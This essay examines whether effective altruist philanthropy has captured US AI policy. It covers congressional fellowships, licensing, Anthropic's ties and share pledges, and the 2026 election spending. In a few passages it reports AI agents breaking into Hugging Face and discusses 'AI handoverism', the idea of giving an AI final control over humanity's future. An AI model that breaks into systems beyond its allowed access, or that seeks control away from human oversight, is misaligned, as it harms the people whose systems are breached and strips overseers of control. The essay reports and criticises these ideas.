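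The influence that critics saw in 2023 also proved easy to reverse. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a 2024 lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Representative Ted Lieu had earlier said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and wanted regulation. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

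In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September House members from both parties urged their leaders to act on "warning shots" before a true catastrophe, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). That month Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The break-in was alarming even without grant-funded advocacy. But about a month before the disclosure, Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill requiring companies to report such incidents, and years of paid policy work may have made ideas of that kind easier for legislators to find.

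Access has therefore probably changed the agenda somewhat. A better test would compare similar offices with and without fellows, before and after placement, and count the hearings each office held and the bills it wrote. Without that comparison, critics can show that the funder's people were present when the agenda changed, but not how much of the change they caused.

### Whether present harms lose out

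Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concern with speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing. She feared that it would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so advocates may get a single chance at legislation. If hearings during that time focus on catastrophe, lawmakers may not get to other problems.

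RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside others. Analysts can do that, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress. Raji added that her own side was outgunned. That September, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups had held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. But she thought these groups were far less coordinated than those Open Philanthropy financed.

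AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, gives a more theoretical reason for the same worry. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them. If you multiply even a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result exceeds any harm that affects only people alive today, so even a certain violation of someone's rights can never outweigh it. They add that such violations might themselves lead to disaster, by weakening democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They think longtermists neglect this possibility because it is hard to model.

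Their argument works against anyone who ranks all causes by that sum alone. It works less well against the funder's budget, since an organisation that strictly followed the sum would not have promised billions of dollars for malaria and other global health work. It also has little bearing on people who fear that AI could kill them or their children within a few decades, because their concern does not depend on the distant future.

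Müller and Spielkamp offer a fellow in Senator Heinrich's office as an example of direct influence. Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed Max Katz there in 2022, and Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. The timing suggests that the fellowship mattered but doesn't prove it. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is a simpler explanation of why Schumer picked him. The example still shows how a modest grant can place someone close to power, though the funder may just have been lucky that Schumer chose the senator hosting its fellow. None of these critics uses the term "elite capture", but their claim that well-funded concerns displace other people's resembles Táíwò's story about the syllabuses and the prisons.

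Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, they reported three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

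Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every condition. This is strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias or lost privacy, and critics should stop making that claim.

The survey experiment does not settle Venkatasubramanian's claim about Congress. Respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but legislators have few staff and little floor time, so one subject can displace another even when everyone involved cares about both. A committee that spends a morning on bioweapons cannot spend the same morning on biased hiring software. A few headlines are also a much weaker influence than an adviser who works in a legislator's office for a year.

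Some evidence suggests that present harms can still win Congress's attention. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The two agendas can also be pursued together. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 elections, the industry group Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hoped for more attention to consumer protection. One law and one lobby group's wishes cannot show how much time other problems lost, but they suggest that Congress has more than one chance to legislate on AI, which weakens the critics' most specific argument.

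### The 2026 elections

Defenders of AI safety funding often point out that the AI industry has far more money, and they can cite the 2026 campaign as evidence. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) with $100 million each. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back one network, Leading the Future. A second group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend at least $100 million on electing supporters of President Trump's AI agenda, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump's AI Agenda* (2026). David Sacks, who had accused AI safety donors of manufacturing public distrust, backed the group.

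On the other side, Anthropic announced in February a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. By mid-October, Axios was reporting that AI safety money was flooding into political races. The industry's announced budgets were still several times as large as Anthropic's gift, though it may not spend all of that money. The two camps also overlap, since Anthropic is itself one of the largest AI companies.

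The charge of capture can hold even if effective altruist donors are outspent, because the public has no say in a contest between small groups of rich people. Campaign contributions and foundation grants also buy different things. American law bars charitable foundations from paying for election campaigns, so these contributions come from companies and individuals and are weak evidence of what Good Ventures' grants achieve. A salary for one adviser in an office with no other expert may affect a bill more than a million dollars of television advertising.

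The comparison does matter for the second premise, that the money changes what happens. If industry groups can outbid safety donors and scare politicians away from the subject, then safety donors steer AI policy less than you would expect from their grants alone. Anyone who says effective altruists have captured Washington also has to explain why capture by industry doesn't matter more. Raji and Venkatasubramanian can easily accept this, since they were worried about the industry too.

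Voters may hear little of this fight, as one race shows. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state AI safety law, ran for Congress, and Leading the Future made him its main target. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter essay, cites federal filings showing that one of the network's committees spent more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements attacked his past work at the software company Palantir and accused him of enabling deportations. They gave voters no information about the AI policy that their sponsors were paying to change. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, campaign money buys the most influence where voters are uninformed.

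## Whose interests the money serves

A grant can make its donor richer, more admired or more powerful, or it can simply advance a belief that the donor holds and most people don't. Táíwò's phrase "interests and aims" covers all these cases, but they call for different evidence. Shareholdings, and rules that favour particular firms, can reveal a financial motive. To show that a sincere aim is narrow, a critic needs evidence that the public wants something else.

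### Shares, seats and relatives

In its 2023 investigation, Politico traced links between Open Philanthropy and two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been a roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jason Matheny of RAND had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

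Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers stand to gain, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work, not shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his own investment to philanthropy.

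Some of these ties have since loosened. Matheny left the trust at the end of 2023, and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna also gave up their stake. A spokesperson said the couple had transferred it to an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Meanwhile, staff have moved to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in 2025, and Joe Carlsmith followed in November of that year. Carlsmith had led the team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

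It is therefore hard to argue that Moskovitz and Tuna fund AI safety to get richer. But giving the shares away does not remove every reason to want them to rise. If a nonprofit holds Anthropic stock, a higher price means more money for charity. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, has now been promised shares from Coefficient's AI and biosecurity investments. Someone who wants to buy as many bed nets as possible therefore has an unselfish reason to hope that AI companies prosper. That hope could bias a grantmaker's judgement about regulation much as greed would, and the bias would be harder to notice because the motive feels generous.

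The people who receive grants have interests too. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement increasingly limits its concern to other effective altruists. Billions of dollars for malaria are a large exception. The complaint fits AI safety better, since much of the money there pays the salaries of researchers and advisers who share the funder's outlook. Like researchers in most fields, they have a financial stake in the view that their subject is urgent.

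### Who would pay for licensing

The dispute over licensing is the best test of whether the policies these people favour would enrich the companies they are tied to. In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Several experts at institutions funded by Open Philanthropy supported licensing, including Matheny and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, objected that only some companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources and give smaller developers an advantage.

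Raji's argument assumes that compliance has a large fixed cost that small firms would have to pay. Suppose that testing, security and lawyers cost $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on the licence, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 50%. Levine's argument assumes that the law covers only the most powerful models, so the large company would have a cost that the small one doesn't.

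Both can be right, because they have different firms in mind. A start-up that builds modest tools would gain from Levine's exemption, but one that hopes to overtake OpenAI would eventually have to cross the threshold and owe the $50 million before it had OpenAI's revenue. The licence adds little if training a competitive model already costs billions. But if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays where it is, the law will cover more small firms, and Raji's objection will grow stronger.

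A regulator can also refuse a licence, which might protect incumbents from competition even if applying cost little. Some supporters backed licensing partly because it would limit the number of developers. The plan that RAND's Jeff Alstott sent round Washington aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. If those systems are as dangerous as Alstott believes, everyone might benefit from having fewer of them, including people who would never have voted for the policy. If they are not, the policy would protect incumbents without benefiting the public.

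The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A funder that wanted to enrich Anthropic would hardly have chosen a policy that one of its founders publicly rejected. The laws that Coefficient praises now, such as California's SB 53, do not require developers to get permission to operate, so Raji's objection to licensing is much weaker against them.

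### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, before the AI boom, but the next large donors to AI safety may owe theirs to an AI company. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, and one percent of that would be roughly what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. The founders would keep shares worth about $28 billion.

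None of this money is certain. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's listing documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. The founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell. About half the staff also take part in a donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch put the staff's pledges at $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion. A separate company fund holds another 5% of the shares. The estimated combined value of the staff pledges, the match and the fund fell from $156 billion to $144 billion as the share price slipped over the first few days of trading.

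Some effective altruists fear that this money could capture the groups meant to watch Anthropic. Many of the organisations that test AI models or assess companies' safety policies depend on donors from the movement. If most of those donors own Anthropic shares, an organisation that wants to say the company should stop training a model has to consider how saying so would affect its own income, even if nobody threatens it. Anthropic's employees will tend to admire research that resembles their own idea of safety, so groups that help the company improve its tests may grow, while groups that want it to shut down may struggle to pay their staff. The usual comparison is with a drug company that pays for the institute evaluating its drugs. Even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, outsiders would be right to want another institute.

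A watchdog that can no longer afford to publish a damaging finding has a conflict of interest, which is a good enough reason to act. People who make this argument sometimes call that capture, even if the watchdog never has such a finding to publish, but the word fits only once a finding has been softened or a project dropped. Comparing budgets over the next several years could help show whether capture has happened. The fear will have proved justified if groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow much more slowly than groups whose tests feed into the companies' voluntary policies, and the quality of their work does not explain the gap.

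The two sides are already close, as an early case shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, as one of two outside investigators. That grant did not come from OpenAI. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Independence will be harder to maintain when a group funded by Anthropic shares has to investigate Anthropic.

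The new donors may not act as a bloc. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and they don't all want the same things. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, which effective altruists don't usually recommend as a cause. The founders were also interested in charity before they needed good publicity. Pollard reports that Dario Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes do the most good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

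Spreading the risk in this way protects a charity if one donor loses interest, but it helps less if twenty donors all hold the same stock. Safeguards such as Moskovitz's pledge and the transfer of his stake mostly prevent personal profit, which is not what threatens a watchdog's independence. Donors could do more to protect that independence by selling their shares before making grants, committing money for several years at a time, and letting an intermediary they cannot overrule choose the recipients. Anthropic says it will disclose more in the coming months about how its fund will be governed, so it still has time to adopt rules like these.

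In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The second charge is more serious. A follow-up essay, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), describes a belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI final control over its future, and calls it mainstream among effective altruists. It cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. The essay appeared a week after Amodei rejected the idea.

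If Williams is right about how popular handover is, it is the clearest example of a narrow aim in this dispute. A small group favours it, the public strongly dislikes it, and nobody could reverse it if it went badly. But an estimate of what people in a community believe doesn't show what their funders pay for. Coefficient lists AI escaping human control among the dangers it spends money to prevent. A critic would have to find grants that promote handover, or evidence that researchers who favour it have quietly steered their work toward it. Williams's point about closeness does not depend on this. People will find it hard to campaign for closing a company where their friends work and which may soon pay their salaries, whatever they think about the distant future.

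### Whether longtermism launders reputations

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks the arrangement gives AI companies respectability. In an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) compares longtermism to the "green-washing" of gas companies that advertise their work with conservationists. Longtermists hold that humanity could have a vast and happy future if it survives the arrival of very powerful AI. Crary argues that this belief makes building such AI safely look like the most important philanthropic project, and makes AI's current harms to privacy, workers and the environment look small. She does not use the term "elite capture".

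Much of the talk is a history of longtermism, which Crary argues came before effective altruism, although it is usually described as a late offshoot. In the 1990s, Nick Bostrom belonged to an email list for transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people overcome ageing and the other limits of the human condition. He later recast their ideas in the language of academic philosophy, and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill brought them to a wide readership in books that do not mention transhumanism. Rich technologists were delighted, and Elon Musk shared a link to Bostrom's 2003 paper on space colonisation, calling it "likely the most important paper ever written". Donors with technology fortunes also funded institutes that did such work. Vitalik Buterin alone gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million in 2021.

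This history supports a different conclusion from Crary's. If the ideas were circulating on an obscure email list years before the AI companies existed, the companies did not invent them as publicity. But donors could choose which ideas to fund. Many philosophers wrote about the future in those years, and billionaires funded institutes for the ones whose work appealed to them. That is a good reason to ask who paid for an idea's success, though it does not show whether the idea is true.

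Longtermism is also awkward advertising for AI companies, because longtermists warn that AI may kill everyone on Earth. Crary herself mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worries about the same catastrophe and wants governments to halt AI research, by force if necessary. A longtermist defence of Anthropic or OpenAI needs the further claim that dangerous AI is coming anyway and that careful people had better build it first. That claim does flatter the companies, and it is the one that most needs checking by people with no stake in them.

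Crary also makes a separate moral objection. Like Müller and Spielkamp, she argues that longtermist calculations can be used to excuse almost any injustice today. The same reply applies, since AI safety work can also protect people now alive. She adds that such calculations miss injustices that can only be understood through the history of the institutions behind them. She proposes keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the parts of universities that study society by other methods. The first proposal would restrict the AI industry's money as well as the safety donors'.

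### The Trump administration's version

By September 2026, association with effective altruism was unlikely to help anyone's reputation in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, collected attacks on the movement. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". David Sacks, then still at the White House, had made the economic argument in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups.

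In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026), an executive at the software company Palantir, says that the effective altruist movement's money drives discussion of AI safety and that its members want to restrict the public's access to AI. Sankar likens them to Lenin's vanguard of revolutionaries. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that the movement built a fake grassroots campaign to recruit conservatives, and that institutions with hardly any conservatives would write and enforce the resulting standards.

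Only the last complaint, about who would be in the room, is close to Táíwò's argument. These critics allege a plot, while he describes a system that doesn't need one. He and Stein want to move power from donors to the people affected by donors' decisions, whereas the administration wants less regulation, which would leave decisions with AI companies and their investors. Since Táíwò treats "elite" as a relation between groups, a Pentagon official or a Palantir executive is as much an elite, in relation to the public, as a foundation's programme officer. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation attack the movement partly to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. That motive does not make Sacks wrong, but to support his charge he still has to name a rule that helps Anthropic at the public's expense.

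His best evidence is that Anthropic spends heavily on politics. By November 2026, it had given $40 million that year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This money came from a company rather than a foundation, and a company that lobbies for rules on its own industry deserves suspicion. But not everyone who worries about AI is Anthropic's ally.

Safety groups have repeatedly fought AI companies over federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides the states' own AI laws. In July 2025, after they and many others had campaigned against a moratorium on state AI regulation, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. When a draft of Anthropic's preferred federal bill leaked in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized that too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state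 law. He writes a newsletter about AI and takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, so he should be a supporter of Anthropic if Sacks's theory is right.

During its court battle with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several AI safety nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, and sought information about their funding. This counts strongly against the idea that AI safety is a front for the industry as a whole. It counts less against the narrower claim about Anthropic, because Anthropic might gain from OpenAI's troubles. Mowshowitz's criticism is better evidence on that claim.

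### Whether public agreement answers the charge

Safety advocates can also point to public opinion. Forlini cites a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If most people share this worry, it is no longer confined to a few donors, and work on it looks much less narrow than it did when a handful of researchers were discussing it online.

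But the poll measured views about a danger, not about the particular responses that grants pay for. Someone who fears extinction might think a ban on advanced AI, a tax on AI companies or a new regulator would be more useful than a fellowship in a Senate office. The same person might fear losing their job even more. Agreement about the risk therefore supports the general aim of AI safety, but it doesn't show whether the public would choose Coefficient's methods or the share of its spending that goes to catastrophic risks.

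The money could also have helped to produce the agreement. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, and donors have paid for many of the researchers and campaigners whom journalists quote. But people have had many other reasons to worry, such as using the products themselves and reading about the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began blaming effective altruists for it. If donors had simply manufactured the fear, one might expect it to weaken when officials told the public who was paying.

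A worry may be justified even if money helped to spread it. Health charities paid to tell people that smoking causes cancer, and those who learned it that way were not deceived. It matters more whether people heard the opposing case and could have rejected the message. With AI they plainly could, since the industry and the White House have both argued loudly against the worry. Public opinion does not always favour the movement. If Williams is right that most people want nothing to do with handing control to AI, any donor who worked toward handing it over would be pursuing a narrow aim, by the same test that makes preventing a catastrophe look like a broad one.
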